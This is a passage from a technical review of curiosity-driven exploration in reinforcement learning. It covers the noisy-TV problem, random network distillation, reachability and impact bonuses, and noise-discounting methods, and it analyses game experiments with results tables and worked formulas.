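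All of them played with sticky actions, a test setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the chosen one, here with probability 0.25. Atari games are otherwise almost fully deterministic, so an agent could succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses. The final average scores were:

| Game | RND | Forward-dynamics bonus | No bonus | Average human |
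|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

Rewarding prediction error can help in one game and hurt in another. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forward-dynamics bonus scored less than a sixth as much as the agent with no bonus. The learning curves come from only three runs per method, but that gap is very large. On Venture, the same bonus did nearly as well as RND, while the agent with no bonus scored nothing.

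RND was among the first methods to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. With 1,024 copies running in parallel, its average score rose to about 10,000. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To open the last two doors, the agent must leave two easier ones shut and give up the points for opening them. Agents rarely did this because the curiosity reward was too small to make up for the lost points. They were more likely to spend their time jumping back and forth over a moving skull.

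### The agent between two rooms

At the end of training on Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-dynamics agent went back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions explain why. If the agent has been walking right and now chooses left, the game sometimes makes it take one more step to the right. In the middle of a room, that step moves a small figure by a few pixels, but at the edge it puts the agent in the next room and changes the entire picture.

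The effect on the reward is easy to estimate. If the next observation has one of two sets of features, a distance $d$ apart, and the second occurs with probability $p$, the best single prediction is their weighted average. The squared error that remains is

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

With $p = 0.25$ this is about $0.19\,d^2$. As an invented example, if an unwanted step shifts the features by 1 inside a room and by 10 at the boundary, the permanent reward is about 0.19 inside the room and about 19 at the boundary, a hundred times as much. The controls are equally random everywhere, but the agent can choose the place where that randomness changes the picture most.

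In Montezuma's Revenge, the test setting and the layout of the rooms together created an unintended noisy TV. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

RND does not keep rewarding the agent for staying at the boundary. Its predictor takes the current room as input and learns to match the target's output for it, rather than predicting which room comes next. After enough crossings, it can match the target's output for both rooms.

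### "Immune to the noisy-TV problem"

In its announcement, OpenAI goes further than the experiment by stating that RND is "immune to the noisy-TV problem" because its target is deterministic and its predictor has the same architecture as the target. Whether that is true depends on what the television shows.

If a television picks at random among eight pictures, RND's predictor only needs to learn the target network's output for those eight. Once it has, the television gives the agent no more intrinsic reward. The same is true of any television with a small fixed set of images.

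When a television shows fresh static, the target network still gives one fixed output for each frame, so the prediction problem is as deterministic as before. But every frame is new. The predictor has not trained on it before and never will again, so its error comes from the first cause on the list, too little data. OpenAI's argument rules out errors caused by randomness in the target's output, but with static the randomness is in the input.

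Static can still become boring if the predictor generalizes from old frames to new ones. A simplified case shows how long this might take. Let the target be linear, a weighted sum of $d$ pixels, and let every pixel of the static be independent. A linear predictor trained to convergence on $n$ frames matches the target along the $n$ directions those frames span and nowhere else, so its expected error on a new frame is the fraction

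$$1 - \frac{n}{d}$$

of the error it began with. The Atari experiments used images of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes $d = 7{,}056$. After a thousand frames of static, the reward has fallen by only 14%, and it reaches zero after 7,056. Views of a corridor vary in far fewer ways, so they lose their reward much sooner. Real targets are not linear, and the numbers grow quickly with complexity. A target that also used products of pairs of pixels would have about 25 million more coefficients to learn. An agent could watch static for a very long time before its predictor mastered a target like that, and in the meantime the corridors would pay less than the screen.

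In later tests, agents using random network distillation did get trapped, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the method remains vulnerable when the trap contains many new images. As with any reward for unfamiliar images, new images can trap the agent even if they aren't random.

Bhaskara and Wang tested two versions of RND on a toy grid that was half predictable and half noise. When the networks received the noisy observation, the agent failed in the same way as one rewarded for plain prediction error. When they received the underlying state instead, the agent did better, although it still spent only 32% of its late steps in the predictable half. The algorithm was the same in both versions, so the improvement came from the noise-free input, which an agent that sees the world through a camera doesn't have.

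### Remembering past surprises

*Beyond Surprise*, whose maze lets the agent generate new white noise at any time, proposed a surprise memory in 2023 to fix this problem. RND calculates an error for each output of the target, but its reward depends only on the overall size of these errors. The surprise memory uses the individual errors and rewards the agent when their pattern is new, so a large error of a familiar kind earns little reward.

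The memory consists of a short-term store and an autoencoder that learns across episodes. The store holds the last 128 error lists of the current episode and approximates the newest one as a weighted combination of them. The autoencoder then compresses the newest list together with this approximation and reconstructs both. The reconstruction error is the intrinsic reward. *Beyond Surprise* suggests that an autoencoder can also reconstruct patternless errors, by learning to copy its input to its output.

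In the noisy maze, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a red box. RND with the memory reached an average return of about 0.9, roughly 25% above plain RND. An agent with no curiosity bonus reached 0.85, so plain RND did worse than no bonus, and RND with the memory did slightly better. The agent with the memory watched the television less often, but static still earned it a larger bonus than any other sight in the maze. This is not surprising, because the autoencoder's middle layer has only 32 units and can't carry a full copy of an error list with 512 independent entries, so the autoencoder can reproduce pure noise only in part.

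A version that counted similar error lists instead of rebuilding them did much worse. According to the paper, counting cannot handle white noise because every pattern is new, so the reward stays high. The memory helped most in games without an added television. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored 5,187 with the memory and 2,475 without it.

### What the error measures

RND was successful for years with little theory to explain why. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what its error measures when the networks are infinitely wide, which makes the mathematics of training simple. The paper compares RND with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Disagreement among the members indicates that the data doesn't determine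 the answer, so the variance of their predictions is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The paper proves that, for infinitely wide networks, RND's expected squared error equals this variance up to a factor of two. In a numerical test with ten training points, the two quantities grew closer as the networks became wider. The relationship for networks of ordinary width, which change their internal features as they learn, is still an open question.

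The result supports using RND as a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which searches hard games with a tree of saved positions, uses RND instead of ensembles for this reason. But the theorem does not imply that RND resists static, because the ensemble takes the frame itself as input, and its members' outputs differ on a frame unlike any they have trained on, whether it shows a new room or new noise.

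Other work from these years finds faults in the reward even without noise. *Does Novelty Based Exploration Maximize Novelty* reports that the error does not always fall with the number of visits, even in simple grid worlds. Fang and colleagues object that nobody can say how quickly it should fall, since that depends on the details of training. Their remedy, oddly, puts randomness back into the target. Each time the agent visits a state, the target's output is a random draw with a fixed mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The best the predictor can do after $n$ visits is to output the average of the $n$ draws, and the expected squared distance of that average from the mean is

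$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat f - \mu\big\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The reward is this distance from the mean, not from the latest draw, so the added noise does not create a noise floor. An ideal predictor would therefore reproduce a visit count, while a real one adds some error. With $\sigma = 0$ the method reduces to RND. The method makes the reward for familiar places fade at a known rate, but it still rewards a frame of static that appears only once, because the correct count for that frame is one.

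The opposite fault is a reward that disappears too early. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) analyses cases in which the predictor's error collapses on inputs it has never seen, which the 2018 digit experiment had seemed to rule out. This happens when the random target network produces a function with too little fine detail, so a predictor that has learned it in one region also predicts it correctly in others. The paper replaces the target with one whose level of detail the designer can set directly, and reports better detection of new states and better scores.

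Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, reached a similar conclusion with a closely related reward, in which one network learns to cancel the output of a fixed random one. In a small regression test, the usual kind of random network was almost linear, and the estimated uncertainty vanished in the gaps between clusters of data. The uncertainty remained when the fixed network was built from random cosine waves. They also found that a shifting curiosity reward degrades the networks that have to track it. In a U-shaped maze, a growing share of the neurons went inactive and exploration stalled, unless the researchers regularly moved the weights partway back toward random values.

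The linear example also shows why detail in the target matters for the television. After 7,056 frames of static, the linear predictor has learned the target completely, so the agent gets no reward for static or for rooms it has yet to enter. Something similar may have happened when Hou and colleagues tested RND on MountainCar, a control problem in which the agent observes two numbers, a position and a velocity. When they added an action that replaced both with random values, the share of the state space the agent covered fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. Two random numbers soon cover most of the range of real observations, so the noise could have made real states familiar before the agent reached them. A more detailed target would keep unvisited states rewarding for longer, but it would do the same for static.

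## Novelty that agents create with their own actions

An agent rewarded for new or unpredictable images can often produce them itself. In published experiments, agents have earned curiosity rewards by setting off random events, changing their view in ways their models could not predict, and prolonging situations that are rare or hard to stay in. Similar rewards led to both useless behaviours and impressive skills.

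### Setting off random events

In their large-scale study in 2018, Burda and colleagues tested the television thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the first room and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the ninth, the farthest away. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. The researchers then placed a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested two curiosity rewards, one based on random features and one on inverse-dynamics features, each added to the reward for the goal.

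Both kinds of agent learned far more slowly than in the maze without a television, but some eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. Others have retold this result as more severe than it was. Savinov and colleagues, for instance, describe an agent that learns to switch channels forever instead of moving. The reward for the goal probably explains why some agents recovered. A policy that still acts partly at random will sometimes leave the television and find the goal, and the goal's reward can then compete with the reward for changing channels. An agent rewarded only for curiosity would not have this reason to stay away from the television.

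In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) describe a similar trap, which they noticed in gameplay videos of the unmodified Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a car through a maze, robs banks and avoids the police. The car can drop dynamite and can leave the maze through the sides of the screen. The banks move to new random positions every time the car leaves or enters. An agent with the intrinsic curiosity module and no access to the score kept driving out of the maze and back in, dropping dynamite as it went. Its forward model could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

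Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured the trap's effect on exploration by counting how many pixels of the screen the car covered in an average episode. The agent explored at first, but its coverage fell as it settled into the trap. The same agent did not get trapped when they subtracted an estimate of the noise from its reward, which supports their explanation that unpredictability attracted it. Most of the other agents they tested were not much affected by the trap either, although they did not explore the maze particularly well.

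Newer agents have the same weakness. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared seven curiosity rewards in one kind of agent, which learns a model of its world and trains its policy on imagined sequences of about 15 steps. The researchers added a source of noise that depended on the agent's actions to three grid mazes whose layout changed every episode. Success rates fell to almost zero in all three mazes with random network distillation and the curiosity module. The same happened with APT, which rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many different states, and E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode.

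Only two of the seven rewards continued to produce successes, and both use the disagreement within an ensemble of models. A reward that multiplied ensemble disagreement by E3B's bonus failed along with the rest. APT also failed, even though in the clean version of one maze it had roughly twice as many successes as the method that Joseph and colleagues proposed.

Joseph and colleagues' results are less clear-cut outside the grid mazes. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, APT, E3B and random network distillation barely got beyond the starting area even without noise, so their failure with noise shows little about the noise's effect. The curiosity module explored the clean maze reasonably well but stalled with noise. In a puzzle with nine buttons, random network distillation kept most of its coverage despite the noise. The harm from action-triggered noise therefore varies between environments,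 though Joseph and colleagues do not establish why the puzzle was easier.

### Firing at the walls

Savinov and Lillicrap described an agent that kept tagging walls with a laser-like gadget in experiments in DMLab, a simulator of three-dimensional mazes. Firing the gadget was one of the simulator's nine standard actions, so the researchers had not picked it to cause trouble. The other eight actions moved or turned the agent.

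Savinov and colleagues trained their agents on hundreds of mazes and tested them on hundreds of others, with new layouts and wall textures in each episode. In the main task, an agent had two minutes to reach a goal as many times as it could, earning 10 points each time and then restarting from a random place. In a harder version, the agent never started in the same room as the goal. The researchers also tested agents in the maze with no task reward and measured how much of the floor each agent covered.

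They compared four agents, all trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One had no curiosity bonus, one had the intrinsic curiosity module, and one had the researchers' own bonus, which is based on how many steps separate an observation from remembered ones. The fourth received a bonus, calculated from its true coordinates, for each new square of floor it visited. Real agents don't have this information, so it serves as a reference for how well a bonus could work.

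| Agent | Points in the harder goal task | Area covered, no task reward | Area covered, no task reward and no fire action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 8.6 | 191 | 217 |
| With curiosity module | 11.2 | 72 | 87 |
| With reachability bonus | 24.7 | 475 | 492 |
| With bonus for new floor squares | 54.3 | 796 | 795 |

With no task reward and no bonus, PPO has nothing to learn from, so the first agent in effect pressed buttons at random. The agent with the curiosity module covered less than half as much floor as the first. Its coverage rose early in training and then fell, while it learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. These results are averages over 30 runs, and the gap in coverage is far larger than the variation between runs.

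A faulty copy of the module is an unlikely explanation, because Savinov and colleagues first tested their version on the VizDoom task from the original paper, where it quickly learned to find the goal every time. The maze in that task never changed, and the agent could only move forward and turn.

Taking the gadget away hardly helped. The curiosity-module agent's score rose from 72 to 87, but the random agent's rose from 191 to 217 because it no longer wasted steps on firing. The curious agent's score therefore rose only from 38% to 40% of the random agent's. After watching videos of the curious agent without the fire action, Savinov and colleagues suspected that it was lingering near walls with varied textures. Close to a wall, a small movement changes most of the picture, which makes the next view harder to predict. They did not test this explanation separately, but the behaviour resembles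 that of the agent that stayed at the boundary between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

Removing one action is a weak fix for the same reason. The agent had found the action that produced the largest errors, and without it, the agent switched to the action with the next largest errors. A designer would have to anticipate each of these actions, and some, such as turning one's head in front of a brick wall, are hard to recognize as exploits before an agent is rewarded for them.

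### Long rallies and dangerous places

Some agents earn curiosity rewards by keeping a situation going. In one test, Burda and colleagues had a single curious agent control both paddles in Pong. The score is meaningless when the same agent plays both sides, so they measured how long each game lasted. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the Atari emulator could handle, and it began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The recorded game length then jumped because of the broken emulator rather than better play.

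The agent also preferred long games when it played against the built-in opponent. According to OpenAI, it tried to prolong the game rather than win. A point for either side ends the rally and brings back an opening position that the forward model already predicts well. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that every step of a rally gives 1 unit of reward, while a point is followed by 50 familiar steps that give only 0.1 each. With a discount factor of 0.99, ending the rally costs the agent

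$$(1 - 0.1)\times\frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} \approx 36 \text{ units}$$

The agent therefore avoids losing points, and it avoids winning them for the same reason.

In Breakout, this preference helps the agent, because staying alive also earns points. OpenAI saw the agent's intrinsic reward spike when a new arrangement of bricks appeared early in training, and again when the agent first cleared the level after several hours. The intrinsic reward works the same way in Pong, where a longer game is not necessarily a better one.

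Random network distillation led to a different behaviour, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that had collected all the points it could reliably get often stayed near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, so the predictor network still makes large errors on them.

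If this explanation is right, the dance needs no randomness and should eventually end. If the agent survives next to the skull for long enough, the situation becomes common and the predictor learns it. The same paper has some evidence of such fading. Agents trained without the game's points scored highest when they were interacting with objects, but they did not keep this up, which Burda and colleagues attribute to the interactions becoming repetitive. They do not report how long the dance lasts. Until it fades, the agent keeps choosing places where it loses a life if it makes a mistake. The same behavior would be a serious problem in a robot.

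### Measuring novelty in steps

In the DMLab mazes, the reachability bonus did far better than the curiosity module. It rewards an observation only if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from anything in its memory. A picture that appears after one press of a button is one step away from the picture before it, so it should get no bonus even if the agent has never seen it.

The agent can't look up these distances, so Savinov and colleagues trained a network to estimate them. They took pairs of observations from the agent's experience. Pairs at most five actions apart served as examples of "near", and pairs much further apart served as examples of "far". The network learned to output a number close to 1 for near pairs and close to 0 for far ones. During an episode, the bonus then works as follows:

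1. The memory is empty at the start of the episode and can hold 200 observations in compressed form.
2. At each step, the network compares the current observation with every one in memory.
3. The algorithm takes the 90th percentile of these outputs as the similarity $C$. The maximum would be the natural choice, but a single wrong output could then decide the result.
4. The bonus is $b = \alpha(\beta - C)$, where α sets its size and β is 0.5 in the maze experiments.
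5. If the bonus is above zero, the observation goes into memory. When the memory is full, it replaces a randomly chosen entry.

The last step matters because storing only novel observations spaces them out. If the memory stored every observation, the current one would always be a single step from the one before, and the agent would never earn a bonus. The formula also penalizes familiar observations, because $b$ is negative whenever $C$ is above 0.5. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that an agent running in circles is penalized once it has completed the first lap.

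To test the method against noise, Savinov and colleagues covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a screen. In some versions an extra action switched the screen to a random photograph of an animal, from a set of 3, 10 or 30. In others the screen showed static, which changed either at every step or only when the agent used the extra action. These are the points in the harder goal task:

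| Screen | PPO alone | Curiosity module | Reachability bonus | Bonus for new floor squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 54.3 |
| 3 photographs, agent switches | 6.5 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| 10 photographs, agent switches | 8.3 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 35.9 |
| 30 photographs, agent switches | 6.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 36.3 |
| Static, changes at every step | 8.7 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 35.5 |
| Static, agent switches | 6.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 35.4 |

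The agent in the last column also lost about a third of its points, even though its bonus is based on true coordinates and cannot reward watching a screen. Much of the harm must therefore come from something other than attraction, most likely from the screen hiding a quarter of the view and feeding noise into the policy. The curiosity module scored below plain PPO in every version, although some of these differences are within the variation between runs.

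The reachability bonus beat both, but its advantage shrank as the number of photographs grew, and with 30 it was barely ahead of PPO alone. Savinov and colleagues don't explain the decline, but their definition of reachability may be the reason. The network should give a low output when the agent is unlikely to get from one observation to the other within a few steps. If a button picks among 3 photographs at random, a particular one turns up within five presses about 87% of the time. With 30 photographs, the figure is 16%, so a specific photograph is hard to reach on purpose. Endless static hurt performance less than 30 photographs did, perhaps because all static looks alike to the network and photographs of different animals look different.

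A second version of the method, which kept training the network alongside the policy, scored higher throughout, including 16.8 points for 30 photographs. Its score also depended much more on whether the agent controlled the noise. It scored 26.0 when the static changed by itself and 12.5 when the agent could switch it.

Even with a perfect estimate of distance, an agent could still earn bonuses from one kind of novelty it creates itself. Suppose a button steps through an endless series of different pictures in a fixed order. The first five pictures are within five presses of the one in memory, so they earn no bonus and the agent doesn't store them. The sixth is six presses away, so it earns a bonus and goes into memory, and the count starts again from there. An agent pressing this button gets a bonus every six steps, as it would walking down an endless corridor, because the distances in steps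 are the same.

This complicates Savinov and colleagues' explanation of the firing. They argue that the view after a shot is one step from the view before it and so is not novel. That is true of a single shot, but if the marks stayed on the wall, a wall with six marks would be six actions away from a clean one. The agent did not exploit this, probably because the network had learned to tell places apart rather than patterns of marks. If so, the agent was protected because the network ignored the marks, not because of how novelty was defined.

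### Rewarding impact

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, took the opposite approach to the agent's influence on what it sees. Their method pays the agent for changing things. It uses the features of the intrinsic curiosity module, but instead of measuring how wrong the forward model was, it measures how far the features moved in one step:

$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\|\phi(x_{t+1})-\phi(x_t)\|}{\sqrt{N(x_{t+1})}}$$

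$N$ is the number of times the agent has visited the new state during the current episode. Opening a door earns a reward even if the agent has opened thousands of doors and can predict the result perfectly, so the reward does not disappear as the model improves.

This is an advantage in mazes that change every episode. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained agents with no task reward on ten-room mazes of this kind. The agent with the curiosity module got as far as the second room, the one with random network distillation the third, and the one with visit counts the fourth, while RIDE's agent explored all ten. The differences were much smaller in a single fixed maze. When the layout is new each time, almost everything is unfamiliar, so a bonus for unfamiliar things no longer guides the agent toward any particular place.

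The division by $\sqrt{N}$ keeps the agent from going back and forth. Without it, an agent in a twelve-room maze learned to alternate between two states with very different features and never visited more than about 10 states per episode. With it, the number rose during training to about 100, as many as the best route to the goal requires.

The square root slows the exploit down without ruling it out. Suppose an episode lasts 240 steps, the limit in the twelve-room maze, and the agent alternates between two states a distance $d$ apart. It visits each of them 120 times, and ignoring discounting, it earns

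$$2d\sum_{n=1}^{120}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 41\,d$$

Without the division, the agent would earn $240\,d$. If it could instead reach a new state at every step, each with a smaller change $d'$, it would earn $240\,d'$. Alternating would then earn more only if $d$ is more than about six times $d'$. In the twelve-room mazes, opening a door earned a trained agent about 3.6 times as much as a step forward, so by this rough measure exploring was the better choice. Alternating could be the better choice in an environment with one switch that causes a very large change.

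Raileanu and Rocktäschel also built a noisy television for a grid maze, a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a certain action. The curiosity module's performance dropped, an agent with visit counts needed more training, and RIDE still solved the task. They argue that nothing causes RIDE's features to include what the agent cannot influence. But the agent does influence this ball, so RIDE's visit count probably explains much of its success. Objects in these mazes come in only six colours, and the agent has seen them all after taking the action a few times. RIDE would have no protection if the action produced fresh static instead, because every frame would be a new state with a count of one, and any features that described the static would change a great deal each time.

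The reward also does not depend on whether a change is desirable, which the researchers list as a possible weakness. They tested this with moving obstacles that ended the episode and carried a 1-point penalty on contact. The agent learned to avoid the obstacles and reach its goal, even though chasing them would have earned large intrinsic rewards. But the task itself penalized the harmful impact. Without such a penalty, an agent would have no guidance to avoid harmful changes, such as breaking crockery in a room full of it.

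### What separates a skill from a trap

Agents trained with the same prediction-error reward that kept them in front of a television also learned to juggle. Burda and colleagues changed a simulated table game so that it had one paddle and two balls, and gave the agent only images and this reward. The agent learned to intercept and strike the balls, and the number of bounces increased during training. A simulated four-legged robot with eight joints learned something like walking with the same reward, though the researchers had no good measure of its progress because it could move in any direction.

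Juggling and channel-changing both produce events that the forward model can't predict. The agent can keep changing channels without becoming more skilled, but it has to reach the two balls in time to keep them bouncing, so it can earn more reward from juggling only by controlling the paddle better. The Pong rallies also depended on growing skill.

OpenAI reports that a curious agent played the game Bowling better than agents trained on a simplified version of the game's score. It thinks the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. The flashing is much like a noisy TV, but it appears only when the player knocks down all the pins, so the agent became good at bowling in order to see it. Whether a source of noise is a trap therefore depends partly on how hard it is to turn on.

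Skill alone doesn't make a behaviour useful, however. Jumping over a skull takes precise timing but doesn't bring the agent any closer to the next room. Walking has a value that juggling lacks because it leads to new places. Savinov and colleagues used their reachability bonus, calculated from a camera on the robot's body, to teach the same type of four-legged robot to move. The simulator's standard plain floor gave the robot nothing to be curious about, so they first covered it with randomly textured tiles, which made walking the way to see new things. The robot then covered about three and a half times as much ground as one moving at random, and about three times as much as one rewarded for each step it stayed upright.

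Breakout's designers did something similar by making long games and high scores go together. We have less reason to expect such a match outside games, so a few successes in video games are weak evidence about an environment that nobody designed for a curious player.

The nine-button puzzle in the tests by Joseph and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate useful exploration from self-generated novelty. Each button flips its own state and that of its neighbours, and the aim is to reach as many arrangements as possible, so the task requires pressing buttons to see what changes. In the version without noise, APT reached about the same coverage as the paper's proposed method but flipped buttons roughly ten times as often. This is a good way to explore unless pressing does some damage, such as wearing out a motor, in which case most of the presses are wasteful.

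One possible way to favour skills is to reward an agent for control. This reward, called empowerment, measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens to it. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared empowerment with other intrinsic rewards in small grid worlds. An agent driven by empowerment alone explored poorly and never got through a narrow passage to the rest of the environment, while agents with other rewards did. In the same simulations, the agent rewarded for novelty met the fewest new states and used the least varied actions.

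## Estimating the unpredictable part and removing it from the reward

An agent rewarded for prediction error can still turn away from a noisy TV if its reward leaves out the errors that noise causes. Aleatoric mapping agents predict how large those errors will be and subtract that estimate from the reward. Curiosity in Hindsight gives the model the random part of the outcome before it predicts the outcome, so errors should come only from what the model has not yet learned about the environment's rules. Both methods, which date from 2022, can mistake something learnable for noise.

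### Predicting the size of the error

In the design by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the forward model has two outputs. One is the usual prediction $\hat\mu$ of the next observation, and the other is a variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$ for each number $x_i$ in it, such as the brightness of a pixel. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$r_t^{i} = \sum_i (x_i - \hat\mu_i)^2 \;-\; w\sum_i \hat\sigma_i^2$$

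The network learns both outputs by minimizing a single loss:

$$L = \sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2} + b\,\log\hat\sigma_i^2\right]$$

A large predicted variance makes the first term small, even if the prediction was badly wrong. The logarithm keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call $b$ the uncertainty budget, although a smaller budget makes the network predict more variance. If the average squared error for a pixel is $E$, the loss is lowest at a variance of $E/b$. The average reward for that pixel is then

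$$E - w\,\frac{E}{b} = \left(1-\frac{w}{b}\right)E$$

Suppose a one-pixel screen shows a brightness of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best prediction is 5, so the squared error is always 25. With $w$ and $b$ both set to 1, the reward falls to 25 − 25 = 0 once the network learns that the variance is 25. Now suppose the agent opens a door for the first time. The network predicts a brightness of 2 with a variance of 1, but the pixel turns out to be 8, so the agent receives a reward of 36 − 1 = 35.

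On most noisy screens, the squared error and the predicted variance cancel only on average. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0 in nine frames out of ten and flashes at 10 in the other, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 9. A dark frame then gives a reward of 1 − 9 = −8 and a flash gives 81 − 9 = 72, which average to zero. But if the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, the average rises to 7.2. A budget of 0.1 prevents this because the network then learns a variance of 90, so even a flash gives 81 − 90 = −9, which is replaced with zero.

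### A benchmark with action-triggered noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested the loss without an agent. A network received an image of a handwritten zero or one and had to predict the next image. After a zero, the same image repeated, while after a one, the next image was a random digit from two to nine. A network trained only on squared error kept making large errors after a one. The network with the variance output predicted a high variance over most of the image, and its reward became about the same for both digits.

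Another experiment used Minigrid, a family of small grid mazes, and gave agents an action that only filled about half of the next observation with random symbols. In mazes with four or six rooms and no noise, aleatoric mapping agents visited about as many states as agents rewarded with plain prediction error, and more than agents with no bonus. When the noise was available, the prediction-error agents explored far less, and random network distillation also did poorly. The aleatoric mapping agents explored almost as much as they had without noise. Agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement also explored well.

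Agents trained on curiosity alone in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, both with and without an extra action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Without the photographs, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better than the aleatoric mapping agent, which predicts raw pixels. When the photographs were available, the aleatoric mapping agent beat all the other methods, including the ensemble that had resisted the noise in Minigrid. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute the ensemble's failure, like that of random network distillation, to the large number of new states the photographs create.

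A further test in Mario used uniformly random pixels instead of photographs. The ensemble did considerably worse than with photographs, and only the aleatoric mapping agent avoided a collapse. This kind of noise may favor that agent, because it only has to learn one mean and one variance for each pixel, and both stay the same however many different frames appear.

The method depends heavily on its settings, as a smaller test in Minigrid showed:

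| Weight $w$ | Budget $b$ | Ratio $w/b$ | New states without noise | New states with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |

These figures come from an early version of the code that recorded only one of 16 parallel copies of the agent, so they are useful mainly for comparing the rows. At a weight of 1, raising the budget from 0.1 to 1 reduced the number of new states from 92 to 5 when noise was available. In theory, the reward for noise should average zero at a ratio of 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that Minigrid observations are mostly empty, so the network tends to predict too little variance. A second possible explanation is that they replaced negative rewards with zero in Minigrid. As with the flashing pixel, positive fluctuations would then continue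 to attract the agent unless the network predicted far more variance than there was.

Overestimating the noise did no visible harm in Minigrid, but the results in Mario are some reason for caution. At a ratio of 0.2, which leaves most of the prediction error in the reward, the agent reached a distance of 1,092 in the clean game and 451 with the noise action. At a ratio of 1, it reached 725 and 814. Removing more of the predicted noise helped when the noise action was available and seemed to hurt in the clean game, though other settings in Mario don't follow a clear pattern.

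Hou and colleagues tested the method again in 2025 with less favourable results. On the handwritten digits, its reward took about 400 training steps to settle near zero, compared with about 150 for their own method. Until then, the random and predictable images earned different rewards, and Hou and colleagues conclude that an agent would temporarily prefer the random ones. In their MountainCar test, the noise action cut the agent's coverage from 33.0% to 13.2%. Even without noise, its coverage was the lowest of the seven methods. A different budget might have helped, but a designer can't tune it to the noise without knowing what kind the agent will meet.

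### Predicting learned features of the future

The second way to discount noise builds on an agent that uses plain prediction error. In 2022, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, in *BYOL-Explore*, presented a curious agent that predicts features of future observations and learns those features from the same loss. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network combines these with past actions into a summary of the history.
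2. From this summary and the actions that follow, the agent predicts the features of several later observations. The Atari agents looked up to eight steps ahead.
3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes the true features. After each training step, it moves 1% of the way toward the current encoder in the Atari experiments.
4. The squared distance between the predicted and true features, both scaled to length 1, is the training loss. The reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors in all the predictions made of it.

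The encoder could make this loss zero by giving every image the same features. Guo and colleagues offer an intuition for why this does not happen: the copy starts with random weights, so the agent first learns to predict random features of the future, which makes the encoder retain information useful for that prediction. The copy would then gradually pick up this information and provide better targets. When they kept the copy fixed, the agent did much worse.

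The agent performed strongly in environments with little randomness. A larger version, trained on the game's points plus the curiosity reward, beat the human reference score on all ten of the hardest Atari exploration games. The researchers also tested the agent on eight three-dimensional tasks, such as knocking a ball down with a bat and placing it on a sensor to open a room. It did well on five and better than humans on four, while random network distillation and the intrinsic curiosity module never scored on most of the tasks.

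Guo and colleagues also tested BYOL-Explore with noise. They doubled the width of the screen in Montezuma's Revenge and filled the right half with random blocks, which changed whenever the agent chose to do nothing. An agent trained with random network distillation kept doing nothing and made no progress. BYOL-Explore played as well as it had without the noise, presumably because the blocks didn't help to predict anything, so its encoder could leave them out.

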